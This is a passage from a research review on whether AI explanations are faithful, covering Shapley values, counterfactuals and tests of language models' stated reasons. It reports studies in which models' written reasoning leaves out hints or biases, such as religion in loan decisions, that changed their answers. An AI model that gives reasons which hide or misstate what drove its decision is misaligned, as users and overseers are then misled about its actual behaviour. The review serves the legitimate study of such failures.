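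Any new sentence might influence a model's answer, so Rastogi also added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. As a further control, Rastogi added each of the two sentences to the profile of a candidate that the model hadn't mentioned. None of these additions changed the answer about the films.

The main experiment had three parts. Part A used three models and four candidates per question, Part B used three other models, and Part C used the models from Part A with six candidates. Each odds ratio in the table is the number of cases where the model switched to the edited candidate only under the first condition, divided by the number where it switched only under the second. The p-values in brackets are corrected for twelve comparisons, and those below 0.05 are significant.

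| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, for the rejected candidate | **3.57 (0.021)** | 1.67 (1.000) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact v. irrelevant sentence, for the unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 3.25 (0.245) | **4.40 (0.017)** |
| Missing fact, for the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 0.83 (1.000) | **2.04 (0.035)** |
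| Irrelevant sentence, for the rejected v. the unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 1.22 (1.000) | **4.00 (0.0008)** |

The best evidence that the stated reasons matter is the ratio of 3.57 in Part A (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). Out of about 380 cases, the missing fact succeeded where the irrelevant sentence failed in 25, and the reverse happened in 7. The result stayed significant when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. In the one-third of cases where the two sentences were most similar in naturalness, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

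Eight of the twelve comparisons were not significant after the correction. They include every comparison in Part B and the one in Part A that Rastogi had designed the study to test, the effect of the fact on the unmentioned candidate. The corresponding result in Part C was significant, but it depended on a single model.

In the strongest result, from Part C, an irrelevant sentence was more likely to make the model switch if it appeared in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned candidate's. The rejected candidate is usually the model's second choice. Before any editing, the models gave it more than twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a small disturbance might be enough to change the decision. Rastogi's test of this idea was inconclusive. A direct measurement of the probabilities pointed the other way, as the irrelevant sentence raised the unmentioned candidate's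 probability more than the rejected candidate's.

The study therefore gives only weak support for the models' stated reasons. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly wrong, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. But a model that doesn't switch may still have given a true reason. A candidate can lack two things it needs, just as our applicant would lose the loan only by losing both the income and the guarantor. Rastogi concludes that we still don't know whether the stated reason caused the original choice, since asking again produces a new decision.

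An early version of the analysis software sometimes recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected. With that error, the study would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A language model can also answer a contrastive question by describing what would have led to the foil. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, imagine a doctor asking what would have made a model predict a low risk of heart disease rather than a high one. The model replies that it would have predicted a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. We can easily test this answer by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

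The researchers tested seven models on tasks small enough to check every possible case. In one task, each model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000, which allows 1,920 combinations. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked, but it was the smallest possible change only 2.89% of the time. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That counterfactual is correct, but we learn very little from it because almost any sensible model would predict a high price for that house. Similarly, "we would have refused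 you if you had a low income and lived in the south" is true of both the income-only lender and the location-only lender.

When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models often suggested changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. A patient might lower their blood pressure by the stated amount and find that the prediction hadn't changed.

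Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since o3 compared the sizes of changes perfectly in a separate test. Inconsistency doesn't explain it either, because when the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. They also read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering. The model never tried to predict its own response, and often wrote as if the decision belonged to some other model. Telling it explicitly to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a different conversation. Learning to justify answers from human examples doesn't reward this either.

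Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks. In one example, a model had to rewrite a maths problem about a box of sweets so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On maths problems, most models hit their target less than 10% of the time. They did much better when the earlier conversation was still visible, and one model went from 0% to 86%. That conversation contained the target number, so the improvement was probably due more to copying than to self-knowledge.

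Larger models may be better at editing a text so that their own classification of it changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from two families to do this with film reviews and sentence pairs. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their main results the larger model of a pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and general ability.

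These findings are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured whether an edit worked and how close it stayed to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. In their example, a model changes a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" into one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable". A model can do this just by knowing what a positive review looks like, without knowing which words determined its own decision. All the models in these three studies are more than a year and a half old, so the success rates may be out of date.

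Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the model first listed the words that had caused its classification and then changed only those. Compared with two simpler prompts, this one produced the edits closest to the original text and the best match with words that people had marked as important, each in 15 of 20 settings. The researchers conclude that such explanations look better but are less faithful. Their figures support this most clearly for the three largest Qwen models, where this prompt had the lowest success rate of the three prompts on both tasks. Across all 20 settings, it did worse than keeping the earlier conversation in context in 13, but better than the plain request in 11. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found mixed effects from a similar prompt. At the least, a closer match with human reasons isn't a reliable sign that an explanation is true of the model.

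### When nobody states the foil

One objection to treating why-questions as contrastive is that people usually just ask "why?", but the foil can be implicit. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, give the example of a Mr. Jones, who opened a window because he was hot. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if the questioner wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action equally well. It is also a poor answer if they wondered why Ms. Smith, who was sitting closer to the window, didn't open it. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg accept that it may be difficult to find out which foil someone has in mind.

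People seem to infer which contrast a questioner means by thinking about what else could have happened. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026), about 50 people read 15 short stories, each with a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose which of three contrasts the questioner meant. Other groups judged what could have happened instead, what seemed likely beforehand, or what was most similar to what happened. The choice of contrast correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened (r = 0.82), and less with similarity (0.62) or likelihood (0.58).

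Language models were worse at this. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B in 12. A small Qwen model picked it in 5, as many as expected from random guessing. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask chatbots why-questions.

A system can also answer for several foils at once. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes this for programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If the user doesn't name a foil, the program finds everything it could have done instead and combines the explanations for all of them. For the lender with three outcomes, the answer would mention location, income and the guarantor. This avoids guessing which foil the user has in mind, but the list could become very long for a system with many possible outputs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest ruling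 out groups of alternatives in stages. A doctor, for example, might first explain why an illness is viral and not bacterial, and then why it is one particular virus.

The objection matters less for a system with only two outputs, since the foil for a "rather than" question is obvious. For other systems, an explanation could state the foil it assumes, so that the user can correct it. Stating the foil would prevent misunderstandings like Willie Sutton's, but it wouldn't make the reason true. A justifier for the location-only lender could easily learn to write "we approved your loan rather than refusing it because your income is high", even though the lender ignores income.

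## Causal influence and the choice of altered inputs

To find out whether high income influenced a decision, we have to change something in the application and run the model again. The result depends on what we change and what we replace it with. A poor choice can make a feature look important even though the model does not use it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations are all-or-nothing, since a set of features either guarantees the output or doesn't. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) uses the same kind of logic but calls the contrastive explanations "necessary reasons".

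This standard is often too strict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output. One such exception would stop a reason from being sufficient. Asking how often a factor makes a difference is more useful. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) describes one such approach, which Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021.

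Split an input x into the factor we are asking about, x_A, and everything else, x_B. Let x′ stand for replacement values. Then

necessity of A = P[M(x′_A, x_B) ≠ M(x)], where x′_A differs from x_A

sufficiency of A = P[M(x_A, x′_B) = M(x)]

A factor's necessity is how often the output changes when we replace only that factor, and its sufficiency is how often the output stays the same when we keep it and replace everything else. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measures both for language models and finds that the three factors the models cite are not reliably the three with the highest scores.

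An input's sufficiency can depend on where we draw the replacement values from. For the location-only lender and a northern, high-income applicant, location has a necessity and sufficiency of 1 whichever source we choose, and income has a necessity of 0. But the sufficiency of income could be 0.5 or 0.9. If we keep the high income and draw a location from all applicants, the lender approves half the time, as often as if we had kept no inputs. If we draw the location from other high-income applicants, it approves 90% of the time, and income looks nearly sufficient.

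*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) instead defines necessity as the probability that the factor is present given the output. High income then also has a necessity of 0.9 among the lender's real applicants, since 45 of the 50 people the lender approves have a high income. The user chooses the distribution, and the necessity would drop to 0.5 under one in which income and location were independent.

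For text, a common test of sufficiency is to delete everything except the words the explanation cites. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard score as s(x) − s(x_R), where s is the model's score for its original answer and x_R contains only the cited words. Suppose a model gives "positive" a score of 0.95 for a whole film review and 0.80 for just the cited words, "engaging" and "enjoyable". The sufficiency score is then 0.15, where lower is better.

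### Strange inputs or tangled ones

A two-word review isn't much like the reviews the model learned from. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue that this is a problem for any explanation that researchers create or evaluate by removing features, because the altered inputs fall outside the training distribution. Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, make a similar complaint about methods that search for the smallest sufficient set of features. If the score drops on the two-word review, the cited words may have been insufficient, or the model may handle fragments poorly.

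Natural inputs have the opposite problem. Among 90 of the lender's 100 applicants, income and location always go together, so no test on those applicants can separate their effects. We can invent more applicants like the other ten, which is harmless here because we know the lender's rule. But a complex model may not have been trained on any similar applicants. It could give an arbitrary answer for a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and we would learn little from that answer about how it treats anyone else.

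Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this shift a major concern for tests that alter inputs without retraining the model. Retraining on the altered inputs, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when they hid important words, would make those inputs familiar to the model. But the retrained model may rely on different features from the one we wanted to explain.

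### Dividing the credit for a loan

Shapley values come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In AI, they assign each input feature a share of the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee popularized the method in 2017 with a software package called SHAP.

The calculation adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order:

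φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here n is the number of features, R is an order, and S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in that order. The value v(S) is the output we expect if we know only the features in S.

If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the location-only lender's expected output is 0.5 when we know nothing about the applicant, because it approves half of all applicants. For the northern, high-income applicant, the output rises to 1 when we know both features, and we divide this increase of 0.5 between income and location. When we know only one feature, we have to fill in the other, either by drawing it from applicants who match on the known feature or by setting it independently of the known feature.

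| Known features | Fill in from matching applicants | Fill in independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| North | 1 | 1 |
| High income and north | 1 | 1 |

With matching applicants, adding income first raises the expected output by 0.4, and location then adds 0.1. In the other order, location adds 0.5 and income adds nothing. The averages are:

- income: ½(0.4 + 0) = 0.2
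- location: ½(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.3

If we fill in the missing feature independently, income adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and location gets 0.5. Both pairs of values sum to 0.5, but only the independent version gives all the credit to the feature the lender uses.

The lender also approves low-income applicants in the north. For them, filling in from matching applicants gives income −0.2 and location 0.7. An applicant would naturally take this to mean that the low income counted against the application, but income had no effect.

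### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that to measure the influence of one input, we should set it to a value without adjusting the others to match. Their reason is that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. In their example, a program outputs its first feature and ignores its second, and the two are always equal in the data. If we instead fill in the other feature to match the data, each feature gets half the credit.

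Lundberg and Lee recommended filling in from the data, but parts of their software set features independently as an approximation because this was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right method and that it was a mistake to try to replace it with something closer to the original theory. Their experiments with linear models were certain to support this view, because they define a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which is also the formula for the independent Shapley value in a linear model.

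Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They then supposed that each applicant could set up to ten features to their average values, in the order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the order came from the independent Shapley values. For a linear model this follows from the same formula, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test, but it shows which ranking would help an applicant who wants a different decision.

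Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for filling in from the data with an example from cancer research. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Then they trained a model that tends to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Filling in from the data identified more of the 40 genes than independent values did, because it also gave credit to genes that were correlated with the ones the model had picked. This helps a biologist deciding which genes to test next, who wants to know about the disease rather than the quirks of one model. However, Chen and colleagues got similar results from independent values by training a different model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the main step in filling in from the data took six hours.

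The loan example is a better argument for filling in from the data. The location-only lender refuses 45 of its 50 low-income applicants. An official worried about the treatment of poor people would want to know this, but income's Shapley value of 0 doesn't show it. Chen and colleagues show a similar effect in a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they fill in from the data, body mass index gets some credit even though it isn't one of the model's inputs. They suggest this could reveal when a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, but add that a simple check for correlations could do the same.

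Altered inputs can also be unrealistic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports Aas, Jullum and Løland's argument that choosing feature values independently can give highly correlated features implausibly large credit, because that credit depends on combinations of values that never occur. This objection is harder to answer because it applies even if we only want to understand the model.

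*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option, which depends on what causes what in the world. Suppose a high income lets people move north, and this explains the whole correlation. Raising someone's income would then make approval more likely, so income gets 0.2. If instead living in the north raises income, or family wealth leads to both, income gets 0. "Would a higher income have helped?" is therefore ambiguous. Typing a larger figure into the form wouldn't help, but earning more might, if the applicant used the money to move.

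Recent releases of widely used Shapley software set features independently by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). People may also find this approach easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the version that analysts rated clearest treats every missing feature as independent, although this makes unrealistic inputs more of a problem. These ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. For someone who asks why the model gave this output, though, Janzing and colleagues seem to be right. The 0.2 for income measures how much income helps us predict the lender's decision, and it is wrong only if someone reads it as income's influence on that decision.

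### Counterfactuals with real cases behind them

A counterfactual input can also fall in a region where the model had no training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show a classifier that labels points red or blue with 98% accuracy. The blue region contains a small red pocket with no red training points. A search for the smallest change that turns a blue point red could end up there. To rule this out, they call a counterfactual justified only if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same label, and the prediction stays the same along the path.

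The researchers sampled many points around each test case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with the other label. Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual in that area, depending on the dataset and classifier. The highest figure was for data on reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The researchers also tried three existing search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods still returned a justified one between 63% and 100% of the time, and at least 94% of the time on the reoffending data.

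Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases is useless to a physician and could be dangerous. This is a good reason not to give one to a physician or a patient. But an unjustified counterfactual still correctly describes what the model would do, and a developer looking for errors would want to know about the red pocket.

### Explanations that work in one population

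*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures as probabilities over the cases that arise in practice. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another case gets the same prediction if the explanation is true of it, even if the system explained that case differently. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, other photographs with zebras should get that label too, including one where the system gave a baobab tree as the explanation.

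The lender's false message scores well on both consistency and sufficiency. If the justifier writes "your income is high" only when the lender approves someone, the message is perfectly consistent. Its sufficiency is 0.9. If the lender enters a new market where high earners are equally likely to live in the north and the south, sufficiency falls to 0.5, even though the model and the message are the same. "You live in the north" has a sufficiency of 1 in both markets.

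The best explanation method can depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split a standard dataset of people's incomes into two groups with different proportions of high earners, and measured the consistency of four methods. Anchors, which states a rule that holds for most of the cases it covers, was the most consistent in one group (0.934), and SHAP was the most consistent in the other (0.885). They advise checking a method on the people or cases it will have to explain before using it. They note that an explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

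Estimates of these measures can be wrong when explanations are very specific. When one method highlighted every word of each film review, no two reviews had the same explanation. The method's estimated scores were both 0, although by definition they should have been 1.

### Letting the model write the inputs

Language models' explanations have the same problem, since a model seldom writes exactly the same explanation twice. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to explanations of any form by examining what the model does with other inputs that could have the same explanation.

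They prove that if the model's output varies among the inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. In the lender example, "your income is high" is sufficient if all high earners live in the north, but not if enough of them live in the south. An explanation avoids this dependence only if it guarantees the output for every input it fits, as the abductive explanations do.

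A lender at least has records of past applicants. Nobody has a list of all the texts that could share a free-text explanation, so Nguyen and colleagues have the model write some. Their measure, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), works like this:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs that would fit it.
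4. It answers each alternative input in the same way as the original.
5. The researchers compare the new outputs with the original output.

If a model's explanation for approving a loan is the applicant's high income, the model has to generate other high-income applicants and assess them. If it refuses many of them, high income wasn't enough to explain the approval.

In other tests, researchers plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. For example, they might ask whether 3! is 3 or 6, and add that the suggested answer is 3. These tests can only find influences that someone thought to plant. SCSuff doesn't have this restriction, and its results agreed with those of the other tests where researchers could use both.

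Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, even though the models had chosen the inputs themselves. The scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy or output uncertainty. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier version of the abstract, described them as uncorrelated. Kalyvas and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success at writing counterfactuals. But a model can write a successful counterfactual without identifying what determined its original answer.

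A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Suppose the lender also rejects incomplete forms, and the model invents some northern applicants with incomplete forms. Living in the north then won't be sufficient for approval, but it still correctly explains why the lender approved this applicant and refused an otherwise identical one in the south. The low scores are therefore better evidence that models leave out relevant conditions than that the reasons they give are wrong.

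High scores worry me more—

suppose a language model decides loans by location but cites income, and all the high earners it invents live in the north. It will approve every one of them, and the false explanation will get a perfect score. A model can easily have learned the correlation between income and location from the same data that made income a plausible reason.

The invented inputs also may not reveal what the model believes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that the confidence levels models report for claims break basic rules of probability, and Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that a single verbal report is not enough to attribute a belief to a model. Writing sample applications is a different task from reporting confidence, but a small change in the instructions might still produce a different set of applicants.

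The model's own inputs are reasonable for testing whether its explanations fit its behaviour by its own standards, but they don't suit an applicant or an official, who needs to know how the lender treats the people who actually apply. Adding a few high earners from the south to the invented applicants would be enough to show that the stated reason is false.

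## Do stated reasons name what moved the answer?

A stated reason can fail by citing a factor that had no effect on the answer, or by leaving out one that did. The message "approved because your income is high" does both if the lender used only location. If the lender used both income and location but mentioned only income, the reason would be true but misleading.

Researchers can show that an explanation omits an influence by planting the influence themselves and checking whether the explanation mentions it. It is harder to show that a cited factor did not influence the answer. If researchers change the factor and the answer stays the same, something else may be supporting that answer.

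### Hints that models don't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added cues to multiple-choice prompts to push models towards particular answers. In one test, they showed a model several solved examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". This pushed the model towards "(A)" on the next question, but the reasoning it wrote before answering didn't mention the pattern and often justified the wrong option. Cues like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks.

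Models that reason at length before answering are better at stating what influenced their answers, but not by enough to rely on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models questions with and without a hint at the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

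The researchers know what changed the answer in these tests because they added it themselves. The situation is also fairly realistic, since people often tell a chatbot which answer they expect.

### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without using hints. They gave 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina isn't. By the same reasoning, the salt flat is south of the river. But when the researchers asked whether it is, the model answered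 no in 126 of 200 attempts, and the reason given was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other and its errors matched a general tendency to favour yes or no on similar questions. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

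*From Plausible to Actionable* criticizes tests of explanations that treat a single run as conclusive, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. This is less of a problem here because the researchers collected ten responses to every question. When they collected many more responses from eight models with low rates of unfaithfulness, an average of 76% of the pairs first classed as unfaithful still qualified. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three levels of randomness.

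It is less certain that the models settled on an answer and then made up reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a change of wording could make a model recall different facts, which then lead it to a different answer. They think this is not the full explanation, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards yes or no in a model's internals before it began to reason. If recall does explain some cases, the models in those cases are like the stocking shoppers as Newell and Shanks describe them. The stated reason would be the immediate cause of the answer, but it would leave out what led to that reason.

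Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04% is consistent with its poor record on hints, because the 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, while the 25% is a share of the cases where a hint had already changed the answer. The low rate shows that the order of the names seldom swayed the model, but not that the model would mention the order if the order did sway it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for unmentioned influences on language models' decisions about hiring, university admissions and loans. A language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and the researchers compared the decisions of seven models. They counted a factor as an unmentioned influence if it had a significant effect on decisions and the models' reasoning cited it in at most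 30% of the cases where the two decisions differed.

One such factor was a sentence about religion in loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision changed. In hiring, each of the seven models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans in at least one version of the test, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The models rarely cited gender or race.

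The overall pattern is better evidence than any single pair. The reported significance level implies that about 350 of the 2,500 pairs of loan applications received different decisions, roughly 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 favouring the other version. Many of these differences were probably due to chance, since the model answered each version only once, and an explanation can't be faulted for leaving out something that had no effect. But chance doesn't explain the surplus of about 90 approvals for the minority religion. The reasoning cited religion in only about 43 of the 350 pairs, so it must have left out a real influence in dozens of cases. The method also misses false denials, because a response that dismisses religion as "not a factor" counts as citing it.

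### Scoring both failures at once

Counting only omissions can give a misleading score. In the Counterfactual Test (Atanasova and colleagues, 2023), researchers insert a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the model's answer changes and its new explanation doesn't contain the inserted word, the explanation fails. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could pass every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, including words that didn't affect its answer.

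They also object that the test only detects changes in the model's top answer. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) addresses both problems. If P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of answer a before and after the insertion, the effect of the inserted word is the total variation distance

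TVD = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Let m be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. Then

CCT = corr(m, TVD)

where the correlation runs over many insertions. A model scores well if it mentions words with large effects more often than words with small ones. For example, one question asked whether some horses were scrawny. Adding the word "joyous" to the description of the horses shifted the probabilities of Llama 2 70B by 0.7, and its explanation mentioned the word.

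The choice of test can change which explanations look better. When Llama 2 70B answered common-sense questions, its explanations left out 24.1% of the words that changed its answer, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, so the common-sense explanations look better on the older test. But they scored worse on the CCT, with 0.083 compared with 0.411 for e-SNLI. They probably did well on the older test because they tended to repeat much of the question, including words that didn't matter.

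Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, also proposed a simpler version, the phi-CCT. It replaces TVD with 1 if the top answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Among all the inserted words, let

- a be the number that changed the answer and appear in the explanation
- b be the number that changed the answer but don't appear (omissions)
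- c be the number that didn't change the answer but do appear (needless citations)
- d be the number that didn't change the answer and don't appear.

Then

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Across the researchers' settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT.

Both scores tend to favour short explanations. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 inserted words change a model's answer, and that we ask the model for either short or long explanations:

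| | a | b | c | d | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 10 | 10 | 49 | 931 | 0.27 |
| Long explanations | 18 | 2 | 441 | 539 | 0.13 |

The short explanations mention 50% of the words that mattered and 5% of those that didn't, while the long ones mention 90% and 45%. Both gaps are 45 points, but the short explanations score twice as high because so few words matter. The imbalance in real data can be even greater. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer.

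Siegel and colleagues therefore also ask for explanations of several lengths and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. The area under this curve, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information about which words were influential and 1 if they separate influential words from the others perfectly. In the example, either length on its own would give 0.725.

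They tested 75 models and found that all these scores rose with accuracy, which rose with model size. This fits Kalyvas and colleagues' finding that larger models write more successful counterfactuals. But most of the tasks tested common sense, where people are likely to find an accurate model's real reasons convincing. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly conceal reasons that people would disapprove of. The tests could miss cases like the loan decisions that depended on religion.

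### Should an explanation mention a trivial word?

In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning the text doesn't settle the question. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning the man must be outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

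*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that sensitivity to tiny changes makes tests like this hard to interpret. The model's explanation is poor because the man was also sweeping the ground in the original text, when the model answered "neutral", so sweeping can't explain why the answer changed. By Lipton's Difference Condition, "greyish" does explain the contrast between the two answers. It seems odd to demand that an explanation mention that word, and most people who asked why the model chose "entailment" would not find it helpful, but a developer would want to know that such a small change can alter the answer.

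Random insertions also often produce unnatural sentences, so Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% that a language model rated most natural. The tests cover only single adjectives and adverbs, and they overlook synonyms. They also don't check what the explanation says about a word, so an explanation could get full credit for mentioning "greyish" even if it wrongly claimed that the word made the model less confident. The choice of altered inputs also affects tests of whether explanations help people predict a model, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

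Different tests may disagree on which explanations are faithful, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of faithfulness in general. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) compares several tests with CC-SHAP, which scores how closely the parts of the input that influenced the answer match those that influenced the explanation. CC-SHAP agreed fairly well with the insertion test on every dataset. Its agreement with another test, which adds mistakes to a model's reasoning, was positive for some combinations of model and task but negative for others.

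### Reasons before and after the answer

The hint tests, the paired questions and the search for biases all examined reasoning that models wrote before answering, but such reasoning may still have no influence on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning short after each sentence and has the model answer at that point. If the answer has stopped changing, the rest of the reasoning probably served only to justify it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, report that both reasoning models and ordinary models trained to follow instructions often use chain of thought this way on common-sense and analytical problems. Models trained to imitate another model's reasoning depended much more on the chain of thought they wrote.

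A post-hoc explanation can still be correct. Siegel and colleagues distinguish "causal" faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from "explanatory" faithfulness, which only requires the text to reflect how the model decided. A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning could in principle mention it if asked afterwards. The 25% and 39% from the hint tests are therefore not estimates of how often post-hoc explanations would mention a hint.

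The 2024 study of the CCT tested three sizes of Llama 2 with the explanation either before or after the answer. Explanations that came after the answer had the higher CCT in five of nine comparisons. They scored higher at all three sizes on e-SNLI, but lower at all three on a task of identifying which of two sentences violates common sense. These results suggest that writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation, but they may not hold for current models, because the study used older models imitating explanations that people had written.

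### Cited reasons with little effect

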